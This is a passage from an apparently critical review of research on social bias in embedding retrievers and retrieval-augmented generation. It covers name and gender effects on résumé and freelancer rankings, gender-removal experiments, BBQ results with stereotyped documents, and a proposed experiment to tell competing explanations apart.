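Wilson and Caliskan applied this method to hiring. They tested three embedding models built on the language model Mistral-7B, using 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They varied the first name on the résumés, using names typical of Black women, Black men, white women or white men. The surname was always Williams, which is about equally common among Black and white Americans. For each model and occupation, they took the 10% of résumés closest to each job description and used a chi-squared test to check whether any group appeared significantly more often than another.

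White names did better in 85.1% of the tests for race, and Black names in 8.6%. Male names did better in 51.9% of the tests for gender, and female names in 11.1%. These are percentages of statistical tests, not of individual applicants chosen. White men did better than Black men in all 27 tests, but white women did better than white men slightly more often than the reverse. The disadvantage of Black men therefore can't be the sum of a penalty for being Black and a penalty for being male.

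Female names did not do best in occupations where most workers are women, as would be expected if stereotypes about jobs had caused the differences. They had an advantage in some tests for engineers, about 15% of whom are women in the United States, but in none for human resources workers, 76.5% of whom are women. Wilson and Caliskan conclude that the models treat white and male as the default regardless of the job. This resembles the hegemonic viewpoint described in "Stochastic Parrots" more than the link between "man" and "computer programmer".

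But how common a name was also affected the results. For the main test, Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that appeared about 5.5 times as often in the Dolma dataset as the Black names, to match the ratio of white to Black people in the US population. When they repeated the test with white names that were as rare as the Black ones, the result reversed, with Black names doing better in 51.9% of the tests and white names in 22.2%.

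Part of the advantage of white names may thus come from their familiarity. An applicant called Latisha would still be at a disadvantage, because Black names are less common and an employer's applicants will not have names matched for frequency. A familiarity effect would also matter for the curation that Bender and colleagues recommend. If rare names do worse, even a dataset that represented every group in proportion to its population would disadvantage minorities, because their names would remain rarer.

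The chi-squared test also makes the differences look more certain than they are. Each racial group had only 40 first names, reused across résumés, but the test counts every use as an independent observation. A few names that a model happens to place oddly could produce a significant result for a whole group. Seshadri and colleagues used the same type of test on four commercial models from OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral, and found significant differences for 3.66% of individual job postings. When they pooled the postings for each occupation, the figure rose to 30.68%. They attribute the increase to the test's sensitivity to sample size rather than to any change in the models' preferences.

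The commercial models also favoured different groups. With Cohere's model, white women were the largest group among the top 10% of résumés in 48.05% of cases, and Black men in 3.90%. With Mistral's, white men were the largest group in 72.73% of cases, and white women in 5.19%. A company that switched from Cohere to Mistral could unintentionally replace a preference for white women with one for white men.

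For a more direct measure of what a name does, Seshadri and colleagues took the résumés that ranked in the top n for a job posting, changed the name on each to one from another group, and counted how many dropped out:

exclusion = résumés that fall out of the top n / n

On average, 45.75% of the résumés dropped out of the top five. Every model still excluded more than 12% from the top 100. Changing race had almost the same effect as changing gender.

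A résumé that starts in the top five has little room to rise, so any disturbance to the scores will push some applicants out, whether or not it favours a group. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also swapped names within the same group, introduced ten random typing errors, and replaced line breaks with spaces. Some of these changes disturbed the rankings about as much as changing race or gender did. The exclusion rates show that the models are fragile, but they aren't enough by themselves to show discrimination, because a model that reorders applicants at random may still treat groups equally on average, even though it treats individuals arbitrarily. Wilson and Caliskan made no comparison within groups, so we can't tell from their study how much of the effect they found would remain after accounting for such a comparison.

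### Masculine and feminine forms

*A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) tests for gender bias without using names. The researchers, who work at Malt, a French marketplace for freelancers, used Google's Gemini models to write 4,019 freelancer profiles in five languages, based on patterns in 660,000 real ones. For 669 of the profiles, they made a twin that differs only in grammatical gender. In one French pair, "un consultant expérimenté" becomes "une consultante expérimentée". They ranked the two versions of each profile separately against the same competitors, using 11 embedding models, 200 detailed project briefs and 200 short queries.

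Three measures describe what happened to the twins:

- **Overlap in the top ten.** Of the cases in which at least one twin reaches the top ten, this is the share in which both do. A value of 1 means that gender never decided who got in.
- **Rank shift.** This is the average number of places between the twins, whichever of them is ahead.
- **Direction.** The researchers order all the shifts by size, so that larger ones count for more, and add up the weights of those that favour the feminine twin (W⁺) and those that favour the masculine twin (W⁻). The result is (W⁺ − W⁻)/(W⁺ + W⁻). It is −1 if every shift favours the masculine twin and 1 if every shift favours the feminine one.

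In English and Dutch, all 11 models had an overlap of 1.00 and an average shift of less than one place. In French, Spanish and German, many rankings changed considerably. The table gives results for the detailed briefs in French:

| Embedding model | Parameters (millions) | Overlap in top ten | Average rank shift | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 small | 118 | 0.00 | 310 | −0.93 |
| E5 base | 278 | 0.20 | 525 | −0.99 |
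| E5 large | 560 | 0.14 | 431 | −0.96 |
| BGE-m3 | 568 | 0.59 | 152 | −0.36 |
| Arctic Embed v2 large | 568 | 0.74 | 114 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 596 | 0.83 | 106 | −0.22 |

With E5 base, when either the masculine or feminine version of a French freelancer reached the top ten, the other version missed it four times out of five. Nearly all the shifts in rank favoured the masculine version. Most of the large shifts occurred far down the list, where no recruiter would look, so the top-ten overlap is the more practical measure.

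Model size doesn't explain the differences. The three E5 models favour masculine profiles about equally, although the largest has almost five times as many parameters as the smallest. The last four models in the table are nearly the same size, but their direction scores range from −0.04 to −0.96. This agrees with Goldberg's objection that the number of parameters is the wrong thing to worry about. Fairness did not require worse search results either, since Arctic Embed v2 large returned the most relevant results on the briefs and showed almost no preference for either gender.

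The results for English don't conflict with those of Wilson and Caliskan. English has few gendered endings, the profiles had no names, and the English twins differ by only a few pronouns, so the models had almost no gender cues to react to. Some models may also seem fair in French because they barely process it. The older Arctic Embed models, for example, focus on English and may not respond to French endings at all.

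The masculine advantage might sometimes come from literal word matching rather than a learned association. If a client's brief asks for "un développeur", a profile with the same masculine word matches it exactly, and a word-matching retriever such as BM25 would prefer that profile too. Jouanneau and colleagues tested no such retriever, so their study can't separate this effect from a bias in the embeddings. Either cause can keep a woman out of the top ten, but if the cause is word matching, rewriting the briefs in neutral language might help more than changing the model.

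### What happens when gender is removed

If gender information in embeddings causes unequal search results, removing it should make the results more equal. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues tested this in *MultiContrievers* (2024) on 25 retrievers they trained themselves. Each retriever started from a different version of BERT, and the versions differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. They then trained each model to place passages from the same document close together and passages from different documents farther apart.

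They first measured how easily a simple program, called a probe, could read a person's gender from the embedding of a biography. A probe that needs only a few examples to predict the remaining labels allows a researcher to store those labels in less space:

compression = length of the labels without the probe / length with the probe

A compression of 1 means that the embedding doesn't help predict gender. Compression was between 9% and 47% higher in the retrievers than in the BERT models they came from, so training for search had made gender easier to extract. It also made occupation easier to extract. A developer therefore can't assume that training a language model for retrieval will remove what it has learned about gender.

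Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues then collected real Google questions about people, some of which specified a gender, such as one about the first female prime minister of a country. The retrievers performed differently on questions about women and about men. To test whether the embeddings caused this difference, the researchers trained a simple classifier to detect gender, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until almost no gender information remained. In the two-position example, this would erase the second number, and both CVs would then score 0.9.

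Performance fell by five points on the gendered questions and did not change on the questions that didn't specify a gender. But the gap between questions about men and questions about women remained as large as before, so the embeddings did not cause it in this test. The researchers suggest that the document collection may have poorer articles about women, or that the questions about women may be harder.

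This is the best causal test so far, and it suggests that the retriever isn't to blame for every unequal result. But the researchers tested only one type of retriever on English text, and their method removes only information that a linear classifier can find. They also measured whether searches about women find the right page, whereas the invented job posting and Wilson and Caliskan's experiment concern whether a search that doesn't mention gender ranks men first. Removing gender information might make a difference there, because both CVs are ranked for the same query.

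### Demographic cues in the query

The user can also supply the demographic information. In *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025) used metamorphic testing, a software engineering method in which a tester makes a change that should not affect the result and checks whether it does. They put each of 21 descriptions of a person, covering race, gender, sexual orientation and age, in front of each of 100 texts, producing 2,100 pairs of original and altered queries. For each query, the small embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 retrieved the four closest matches from about 140,000 online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. One of three small language models then classified the original text as positive, negative or neutral.

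The number of toxic comments among the four changed in 28.5% of the pairs. The final judgement should have stayed the same, but it changed in 18% of the pairs with a model from Mistral, 30% with a Llama model from Meta and 33% with a model from Nvidia.

To measure the retriever separately, Oliveira and colleagues defined a Retriever Robustness Score with two terms:

score = MeanDist + H

MeanDist measures how much the content of the results has changed. It is the average embedding distance between the four original comments and the four new ones, paired one-to-one so that the total distance is as small as possible. H is the share of positions at which the toxicity label has changed. Suppose two comments stay the same, the other two are replaced by comments at distances of 0.8 and 1.0, and one label changes. MeanDist is then 0.45, H is 0.25, and the score is 0.70. A higher score means a less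 robust retriever, despite the score's name.

Splitting the score this way is useful because a retriever can return different comments of the same kind, or similar comments with different labels. The recommended thresholds are less useful. Oliveira and colleagues call any score above 1.31 critical, but 1.31 is the value that the worst quarter of their own results exceeded, so a quarter of the pairs had to be critical. Another retriever's scores could fall in a very different range.

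Racial descriptions accounted for 47% of the changes in toxicity, followed by sexual orientation (29%), gender (13%) and age (8%). Oliveira and colleagues connect this order with "Stochastic Parrots" (2021), writing that the finding extends "the observations of Bender et al." about encoded social hierarchies to the retrieval component of RAG. The data support this extension only weakly.

The 47% is race's share of all the changes, not the rate at which racial descriptions changed the results. The study doesn't report how many of the 21 descriptions concerned race. If ten did, race would account for 48% of the queries and would be no more disruptive than the average description. The order ranks kinds of description by how much they change the results, so it doesn't show a social hierarchy, which would rank groups by how well they are treated. To show one, the researchers would have needed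 to report whether a description such as "Black" brought up more toxic comments than "white" did. They also tried no irrelevant description, such as "tall", so any added words might have changed the results as often.

The retriever also cannot explain all the changes in the final judgements, because the language model received the altered text as well as the retrieved comments. All three language models used the same retriever, but the Mistral model changed its judgement much less often than the other two.

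It can also be right for a retriever to respond to such cues. Someone who adds "for a 70-year-old woman" to a question about heart attack symptoms is asking a different question and should get different pages. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues lost five points by removing gender, which is a measure of how much a retriever loses when it ignores what the user specified. Even in Oliveira and colleagues' test, a retriever that finds comments mentioning the group in the query is working correctly. The fault may lie in using those comments to judge the mood of an unrelated sentence.

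Tests that alter a cue in the documents are better evidence of bias than tests that alter it in the query. Users have usually chosen to include the cue in a query, so a changed result alone doesn't show unfairness. But when the cue is in a document about a person, such as a name on a résumé, and the query doesn't mention it, there is seldom a good reason for the rank to change.

### From embeddings to rankings

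Many audits test only the embeddings, which are easier to measure than a complete search system. Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, examined six models of the kind used to match people with jobs. Yadav works for the staffing company Randstad but used only public data and tested none of the company's systems. The audit compared two ways of adapting an embedding model to a task. In binary classification, the model learns to tell relevant pairs of texts from irrelevant ones. In knowledge distillation, it learns to imitate the detailed output of another model, the teacher.

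The main test used 99,000 biographies from 28 professions. For each profession, Yadav calculated the average cosine similarity between men's and women's biographies, and treated a lower value as a sign of more bias. The average was 0.776 for the original E5 base model and 0.764 after binary classification, which was not a significant change. After distillation, it was 0.599, and similarity fell in all 28 professions. Yadav concludes that the fine-tuning method affects bias.

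However, the similarity between men's and women's biographies can fall for reasons unrelated to gender. E5 places all texts fairly close together, and training can spread them out. If the similarity between two men's biographies also fell from 0.78 to 0.60, men's and women's biographies would be no further apart than those of any two people. Yadav checked for such effects by shifting the embeddings so that their average was zero and removing their strongest common directions. After these corrections, the difference was unstable and sometimes reversed.

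Yadav therefore also relies on a second test, which checks whether a model places a sentence closer to a stereotypical ending than to one that contradicts the stereotype. For professions, the distilled E5 base model leaned towards stereotypes by 0.0129, while the original model's lean of 0.0018 was too small to distinguish from chance. For race, the original model leaned towards stereotypes by 0.0094, while the distilled model's score was close to zero, at −0.0004. Yadav tested each score against zero, not against the other model's score. The results give developers a reason to check a model again after distilling it, but they don't establish that distillation makes models more biased overall.

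The audit includes no rankings, and Yadav states that bias in an embedding space is not proof of bias in search results. In the invented job posting, for example, the woman ranks well below the man only if the embeddings of the two CVs differ by gender, the query's embedding also leans toward one gender, and other applicants score between the two. An audit of the embeddings alone can't measure how often these conditions occur together in an employer's actual searches.

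Unbiased embeddings don't guarantee equal results. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues removed nearly all the gender information they could find, but the performance gap remained.

There is strong evidence, going back to 2016, that both word embeddings and modern retrievers contain social associations. Whether rankings show bias depends on what researchers change. Changing the name on an English résumé can move it in or out of a shortlist, while changing the pronouns has almost no effect. With feminine endings, French freelancers lose places under some models but not others. These results support the warning in "Stochastic Parrots" that biased embeddings could affect decisions nobody sees, though only some of the ranking changes follow a social hierarchy. White and male applicants often gain, but Cohere's model favored white women, and Black names did better once Wilson and Caliskan made the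 white names equally rare.

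## Does retrieval raise or lower the bias of the final answer?

A biased ranking affects a RAG system's answer only if the generator responds to the documents it receives. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, found that retrieved documents can greatly increase the bias of a model's answers. Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, found that retrieved documents usually reduce it. Both results can be correct, because the two teams used very different documents and defined bias differently.

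### The BBQ benchmark

Zhang and colleagues tested their systems on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which Alicia Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. According to *Melange* (2026), BBQ has over 58,000 prompts about nine characteristics, such as age, religion and disability, and two combinations of characteristics.

Each question comes in two versions. In the ambiguous version of one question, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model must choose which of them was the secretary. The text doesn't contain the answer, so the correct choice is "unknown". A model that chooses the woman is following a stereotype about secretaries. The disambiguated version adds that the woman was running the meeting and the man was taking notes, so the correct answer is now the man. Without this second version, a model could get a perfect score by always choosing "unknown".

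For the ambiguous questions, Zhang and colleagues calculated a score called Diff-Bias:

Diff-Bias = (stereotyped answers − counter-stereotyped answers) / all ambiguous questions

Suppose a model answers 100 such questions. It chooses "unknown" 70 times, the person who fits the stereotype 20 times and the other person 10 times. Its Diff-Bias is (20 − 10)/100, or 0.10, which Zhang and colleagues write as 10. A score of 100 means every answer follows the stereotype, and −100 means every answer goes against it. A score of zero is harder to interpret, because a model gets it if it always answers "unknown", which is the correct answer, but also if it never answers "unknown" and guesses evenly between the two people.

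For the disambiguated questions, the score is the model's accuracy when the correct answer fits the stereotype, minus its accuracy when the correct answer contradicts it.

### Documents full of stereotypes

Zhang and colleagues built their document collection from nine datasets made for studying bias. Each of its 64,142 sentences counts as one document. The sentences come in pairs, such as "women don't know how to drive" and "men don't know how to drive", so the team could search only the stereotyped sentences, only the anti-stereotyped ones, or both. For each question, an OpenAI embedding model picked the ten closest sentences, and one of 16 generators answered with those sentences in its prompt.

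The table shows Diff-Bias on the ambiguous gender questions for six of the generators:

| Generator | No retrieval | Stereotyped | Mixed | Anti-stereotyped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.16 | 14.53 | 11.31 | 4.51 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 5.65 | 14.68 | 6.80 | 0.74 |
| Mistral Instruct | −2.83 | 6.30 | 0.69 | −10.47 |
| Qwen 14B Instruct | −2.38 | 4.61 | −3.08 | −8.43 |
| Qwen 72B Instruct | −0.45 | 12.21 | 5.80 | 0.79 |
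| o4-mini | 2.12 | 9.67 | 7.24 | 4.81 |

Stereotyped documents raised the bias scores of all 16 generators, and the increase was statistically significant for ten of them. Qwen 72B Instruct had almost no bias by itself but scored 12.21 with these documents. A company that tests only the generator could therefore badly underestimate the bias of the finished system.

In one example, a boy and a girl have just joined a maths class, and the question is which of them does badly in maths. A smaller Qwen model correctly replied that there wasn't enough information. After the retriever added a sentence claiming that boys are better at maths, the same model chose the girl. The prompt labelled the retrieved sentences "social impressions" and included a warning that they might contain stereotypes and an instruction to concentrate on the question. The documents thus influenced the models' answers despite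 this instruction, although the unusual label may have drawn attention to the stereotypes.

The retrieved documents had much less effect when the question contained the answer. On the disambiguated gender questions, o4-mini was about 96% accurate with every document collection and without retrieval. The risk of bias is greatest when the available facts can't settle the question.

The mixed collection gives a less alarming picture. With it, eight of the 16 generators scored higher than without retrieval and eight scored lower. Only one of these changes was too large for chance, and it was a decrease, from 17.96 to 3.08, in the Japanese model LLM-jp 13B. These results don't show that retrieval itself increases gender bias. They show that the effect depends on what the documents say, which the team confirmed by varying the share of stereotyped sentences:

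| Share of stereotyped documents | Qwen 7B Instruct | Qwen 14B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24.01 | 4.61 |
| 75% | 20.73 | 2.63 |
| 50% | 15.43 | −3.08 |
| 25% | 11.50 | −5.26 |
| 0% | 10.17 | −8.43 |
| No retrieval | 10.02 | −2.38 |

The score fell steadily in both models, but the two differed in how their scores compared with those without retrieval. The 7B model stayed slightly above its score without retrieval even when the collection had no stereotyped sentences. A developer therefore can't rely on a half-and-half collection to produce balanced answers.

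Stereotyped documents also increased average gender bias from 8.96 to 31.76 in the Chinese version of the test and from 1.50 to 11.22 in the Japanese version. Stereotypes about one kind of group could also affect answers about another. The collection covered only gender, age, race and religion, but GPT-3.5's bias score on questions about nationality rose from 17.75 to 24.09 with stereotyped documents. About two-thirds of the sentences retrieved for those questions were about race.

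### Retrievers and preference tuning

Zhang and colleagues also compared retrievers while keeping the mixed collection and the generator fixed. This is a good test of whether a retriever's bias carries over into the answer, and the results fit that idea poorly. BM25 returned the smallest share of stereotyped sentences, 46%, against 49% for the OpenAI embedding model and 59% for Contriever, another dense retriever. Yet BM25 produced the highest Diff-Bias with four of the five generators. GPT-3.5, for example, scored 17.41 with BM25, 11.31 with the OpenAI model and 9.77 with Contriever.

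One possible reason is that BM25 finds sentences that share words with the question. A single sentence about secretaries may affect the board-meeting answer more than several about women in general. However, most differences between retrievers were small, and only GPT-3.5 with BM25 had an ambiguous score clearly above its score without retrieval. The experiment shows that a retriever with no learned associations can contribute to a biased answer if the collection contains stereotypes. It also suggests that the number of stereotyped documents isn't enough to predict how much they will affect the generator.

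On average across three generators, bias on ambiguous questions rose sharply with the first three retrieved documents, then levelled off or declined beyond five.

Zhang and colleagues then gave three generators additional alignment training on 8,000 dialogues about gender, each with a less biased and a more biased reply. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred reply more likely than the rejected one. This moved all three scores closer to zero, both with and without stereotyped documents:

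| Generator | No retrieval, before → after tuning | Stereotyped documents, before → after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 10.02 → 6.25 | 24.01 → 21.68 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 5.65 → 3.42 | 14.68 → 10.06 |
| Qwen 14B Instruct | −2.38 → −1.78 | 4.61 → 3.32 |

The tuning lowered the models' scores but didn't make them reliably resistant to the documents they were given. Stereotyped documents still raised the tuned Qwen 7B model's score by 15.4 points, slightly more than the 14.0 points before tuning. This fits the earlier evidence that alignment training works best in the situations it covers. The dialogues trained the models to reply about gender, but not to disregard ten prejudiced sentences in the prompt.

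### Fewer "unknown" answers

Diff-Bias hides another effect of retrieval. In 14 of the 16 generators, the share of correct "unknown" answers to ambiguous gender questions fell with every collection, including the anti-stereotyped one. Since every other valid answer names one of the two people, the published accuracy and Diff-Bias figures are enough to work out how often a model chose each:

stereotyped share = (1 − accuracy + Diff-Bias) / 2

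For three of the models, the approximate percentages are:

| Generator and documents | Stereotyped | Counter-stereotyped | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no retrieval | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| GPT-3.5, stereotyped | 43 | 29 | 28 |
| GPT-3.5, anti-stereotyped | 41 | 37 | 22 |
| Qwen 72B Instruct, no retrieval | 1 | 1 | 98 |
| Qwen 72B Instruct, stereotyped | 13 | 1 | 86 |
| Qwen 72B Instruct, anti-stereotyped | 8 | 8 | 84 |
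| o4-mini, no retrieval | 3 | 1 | 96 |
| o4-mini, stereotyped | 12 | 2 | 86 |
| o4-mini, anti-stereotyped | 12 | 7 | 80 |

Anti-stereotyped documents slightly lowered GPT-3.5's Diff-Bias, but the model gave more stereotyped answers than it had without any documents. It also gave many more counter-stereotyped answers, and the two increases nearly cancelled out. By the same calculation, anti-stereotyped documents increased stereotyped answers in 11 of the 16 generators. A woman whom a system wrongly takes for the secretary is not helped when the system makes the opposite mistake about someone else.

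*No Free Lunch* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) had already reported the decline in "unknown" answers. It compared three kinds of user: one who doesn't check a document collection for bias, one who removes only well-known biases such as those about race and gender, and one who removes every bias. Fairness often declined even for the third user, whose collection the researchers called fully censored.

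In the published version, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) counted how many of 1,046 BBQ answers were biased. GPT-4o gave 220 biased answers without retrieval, 330 with the censored collection and 360 with a collection of biased documents. GPT-4o mini gave 224 without retrieval, 354 with the censored collection and 340 with the biased one. The censored collection barely changed Qwen3 14B's average bias score on BBQ, which rose from 0.3 to 0.6, but it raised the smaller Qwen3 8B's score from 2.6 to 12.3.

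Hu and colleagues suggest that the documents make a model more confident, so that it names someone when it would otherwise have said it didn't know. The examples in their paper suggest a more specific cause, which is that the model may simply be copying the documents' pattern of definite answers. They made the censored documents from BBQ's disambiguated stories and added the correct answer to each. In one test question, a parent considers lending a car to a child or an elderly mother, and the model must say who was reckless. It named the elderly mother. The five retrieved stories involve other people, but each ends with a question and a definite answer, so the model had five worked examples in which "unknown" was never correct.

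The censored documents still contained stereotypes. BBQ's disambiguated stories give enough evidence to answer their questions, but the correct answer can fit a stereotype. One retrieved story describes an obese student who was no help with a chemistry project and a thin student who was helpful. Hu and colleagues counted this document as fair because its answer was correct. Their result is a warning that accurate documents can lead to biased answers, but it doesn't show how a collection without stereotypes would affect those answers.

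Hu and colleagues also gave models the school records of American students and asked them to predict whether another student was a good reader. With unaltered records, the gap between their predictions for girls and boys widened. Whether this is unfair depends on the standard of fairness, as in the dispute between Goldberg and his critics. If girls in the records do read better, a model that learns from those records will predict high scores for more girls.

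### Ordinary text

Earlier studies retrieved sentences from bias tests, which few organisations would deliberately search. Parihar and Cheng objected that these documents were too short, and retrieved longer passages of ordinary text instead. Their two collections were WikiText-103, a set of good Wikipedia articles with 103 million tokens, and a random 0.5% sample of C4. They divided the text into passages of about 250 words and gave the model the five closest to each query.

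Their main test used sentences with a missing word from three bias datasets, StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias. The model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, had to choose between a stereotyped word s and an anti-stereotyped word a. For one sentence, the score is:

bias = max{0, log P(s) − log P(a)}

With natural logarithms, a score of 2.72 for a single sentence means that the model considers the stereotyped word about 15 times as likely as the other one, and 2.33 means about ten times. The averages were:

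| | No retrieval | WikiText-103 | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 2.72 | 2.33 | 2.31 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 2.77 | 3.41 | 3.53 |

When the model answered directly, retrieval reduced bias for nine of ten characteristics. Two other tests measured how much the model's replies differed between groups, for example in emotional tone. In one, the model completed sentences about people from different groups, and in the other, it replied to conversational remarks, such as a question about how it feels about deaf people. Retrieval made the replies more alike in both tests.

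C4's result doesn't show that training on C4 is harmless, because the experiment only had an already trained model read five passages at a time from a small sample. The result may still seem surprising, since "Stochastic Parrots" criticised C4 for filtering out text by marginalised people. But C4's banned-word list also removed many pages containing slurs, which may have made the passages milder than ordinary web text. This would fit the earlier finding that RETRO's output was more toxic when it retrieved from raw web text than from Wikipedia.

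Results from a second generator, Mistral 7B, weaken the general claim. Its average on the missing-word test rose slightly, from 1.41 to 1.47 with WikiText-103 and 1.56 with C4, although the other two tests again showed less bias. Bias about people's economic status increased for both generators with both collections, rising from 1.44 to about 2.6 for Mistral.

The formula also makes it difficult to tell bias from confidence. It counts a preference for the anti-stereotyped word as zero, not as a negative number. Suppose a model has a log difference of +2 on one sentence and −2 on another. It doesn't favour stereotypes overall, but its average score is (2 + 0)/2, or 1. If extra text in the prompt makes the model half as sure of both choices, the differences become +1 and −1 and the score falls to 0.5, even though the balance between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped choices is the same.

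Step-by-step reasoning could have the opposite effect. Writing an argument for one word will probably make a model more confident in it, and greater confidence in both directions would raise the score. Parihar and Cheng conclude that reasoning reinforces stereotypes, but the average hardly changed with reasoning alone and rose when the model also had retrieved documents. Their reasoning prompt also told the model to cite the documents that supported its choice. A passage on the history of chess can't show whether a particular chess player was Asian or Hispanic, but a model that must find support in it may become more confident in one answer anyway.

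To check whether the written reasoning affected the choice, the researchers cut it off at several points and made the model answer immediately. These early answers matched the final one 60% of the time, which suggests that the later steps mattered. They also report that about 75% of the words in the explanations came from the retrieved documents. This is weaker evidence, because five long passages contain most common English words anyway.

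### Why the studies disagree

The most important differences between the experiments are these:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hu and colleagues (BBQ) | Parihar and Cheng (missing word) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Sentences from bias datasets | Short BBQ stories with answers | Wikipedia or web text |
| Length | One sentence | A few sentences | About 250 words |
| Number retrieved | 10 | 5 | 5 |
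| Can the model answer "unknown"? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What raises the score? | More stereotyped than counter-stereotyped answers | More biased answers | Stronger preference for stereotyped words |

The studies probably disagree mostly because they searched different collections. Zhang and colleagues retrieved sentences that often stated a stereotype about the subject of the question, which Wikipedia passages seldom do. Document length may also contribute, because a prejudiced sentence in a long passage is surrounded by much more text, but nobody has tested length separately.

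The missing-word test also lacks an "unknown" option, so a model must always choose an answer. Zhang's and Hu's results partly reflect models that stopped declining to answer, a harm that retrieval can't cause in this test. If Parihar and Cheng had used BBQ, they might have found less preference for stereotypes but also more unjustified answers.

The generators don't explain much of the difference in results, since both teams tested Llama 3 8B Instruct. Its score in the missing-word test fell by about 15% when it was given ordinary text. On BBQ, its Diff-Bias more than doubled when it was given stereotyped sentences and rose only slightly with mixed ones.

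Parihar and Cheng explain their result by the diversity of the retrieved text, which they believe counteracts stereotypes. A simpler explanation is that any extra text, whatever its content, weakens the model's learned associations. The almost identical scores with WikiText-103 and C4, which are very different collections, support this explanation. So does the example of the two sentences, which shows that a loss of confidence alone would lower the score. The researchers did not make the obvious check of comparing their results with those from a prompt containing random passages. They also worded the prompt with documents differently from the one without, so the new instruction may have affected the scores.

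However, dilution does not work as a general explanation. Zhang and colleagues added ten short sentences in every condition, and the bias went up or down depending on their content. With anti-stereotyped documents, Mistral Instruct's score moved from −2.83 to −10.47, whereas dilution should have brought it closer to zero. Parihar and Cheng's own results also show an increase in economic bias, which is hard to explain if extra text always weakens a model's preferences.

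Other research shows that even a little added context can strengthen stereotypes. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) tested six models on the same choices with different framings. When the prompt presented the text as overheard gossip, five of the models chose stereotypes more often, by three to seven percentage points. Setting the scene in 1990 rather than 2030 had a similar effect on four models. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026), four copies of a DeepSeek model answered one after another, and their bias grew more when they could see more of the earlier text. Because bias was measured by how extreme the answers were, it is again hard to separate confidence from prejudice, but the results give no sign that more text makes a model more neutral.

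Dilution may therefore explain part of the decrease with ordinary text, but it can't explain the increase with stereotyped text. The explanation that best fits all three studies is that a generator follows relevant statements in its documents, and having documents also makes it more likely to answer questions it should leave open.

This only partly supports retrieval as a remedy. An organisation can reduce bias by changing its documents, as the defenders of retrieval hoped. But documents with the opposite stereotype work poorly for questions that lack the necessary facts. The correct answer to those questions is "unknown", and such documents made most of the models less likely to give it.

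### Newer models and agents that search the web

The strongest generators in these experiments, GPT-4o and o4-mini, date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may be better at ignoring irrelevant documents. The results for o4-mini are somewhat encouraging because it handled questions with clear evidence almost perfectly, but its "unknown" answers still fell from 96% to between 80% and 86%, depending on the collection. Open models still show bias even without retrieval. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) found stereotyped BBQ answers in Mistral, Llama and Qwen models, especially about economic status, age and physical appearance, which get less attention in research than race and gender.

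In agentic RAG, the model also decides what to look up. Zhang and colleagues tested two systems with limited control over retrieval, using Qwen 7B Instruct as the generator. Self-RAG lets a model decide when to retrieve and assess what it finds, and CRAG rejects unsuitable documents and searches again. With stereotyped documents, Self-RAG's Diff-Bias rose from 6.95 to 17.61 and CRAG's from 10.02 to 30.01. Self-RAG scored almost as high with anti-stereotyped documents, at 16.47. Checking documents for relevance evidently doesn't protect a model from the prejudice in them, because a stereotype about secretaries is relevant to a question about a secretary.

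Both systems searched the researchers' fixed collection. An agent on the live web would find a different mixture of pages and could steer the search towards its own assumptions. The closest study of such agents, *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026), used 4,800 runs on questions that require weighing evidence to examine how an agent's search decisions change which side is supported by the documents it reads. An agent can cite every source correctly and still reach a one-sided conclusion because it never looked for evidence on the other side. The study doesn't measure social bias, but the same thing could happen if an agent assumed that a famous surgeon was a man and searched accordingly.

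Tests of answers may also miss bias in what agents do. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) cites research in which agents' actions showed implicit bias although the model expressed little bias openly. Evidence on the whole process from question to answer is also limited for ordinary RAG systems. Haque, Fu and colleagues note in *Fair RAG* that researchers have usually studied fairness in retrieval and generation separately.

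### An experiment to separate the explanations

A single experiment could distinguish between the three explanations, provided that it used the same questions, generators and prompt wording throughout. Researchers would add one of four kinds of document to each ambiguous question: random passages, relevant but neutral passages, stereotyped passages, or the same stereotyped passages with the groups swapped. The explanations predict different results:

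| Documents | The model follows the content | Any text dilutes associations | Documents encourage an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No change | Weaker preference either way | Fewer "unknown" answers |
| Relevant, neutral | No change | Same as random | Fewer "unknown" answers |
| Stereotyped | More stereotyped answers | Same as random | Fewer "unknown" answers |
| Groups swapped | More counter-stereotyped answers | Same as random | Fewer "unknown" answers |

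More than one explanation may be true, so the researchers should report the shares of stereotyped, counter-stereotyped and "unknown" answers separately. They should also record log P(s) − log P(a) without setting negative values to zero. If this difference fell for some sentences and rose equally for others, that would indicate dilution. A shift in one direction would indicate that the model was following the documents.

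Two more experiments would resolve the remaining differences between the studies. To test the effect of length, researchers could present each stereotyped sentence alone and then inside 250 words of neutral text. To test whether Hu's models were copying a pattern, they could end some documents with a definite answer and others with a statement that the facts are unclear. If the models went back to answering "unknown" in the second case, developers could prevent much of the damage by changing the format of the documents.

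Repeating all this with and without step-by-step reasoning would show whether reasoning makes the answers more prejudiced or only more certain. To test agents, the researchers could save the pages an agent finds on the live web and replay the search with the groups swapped in some of them. They would also need to record how often ordinary searches return stereotyped pages. The existing experiments show what happens when a generator reads such pages, but the risk to an ordinary user depends just as much on how often it reads them.

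## Can the retriever be used to correct the bias?

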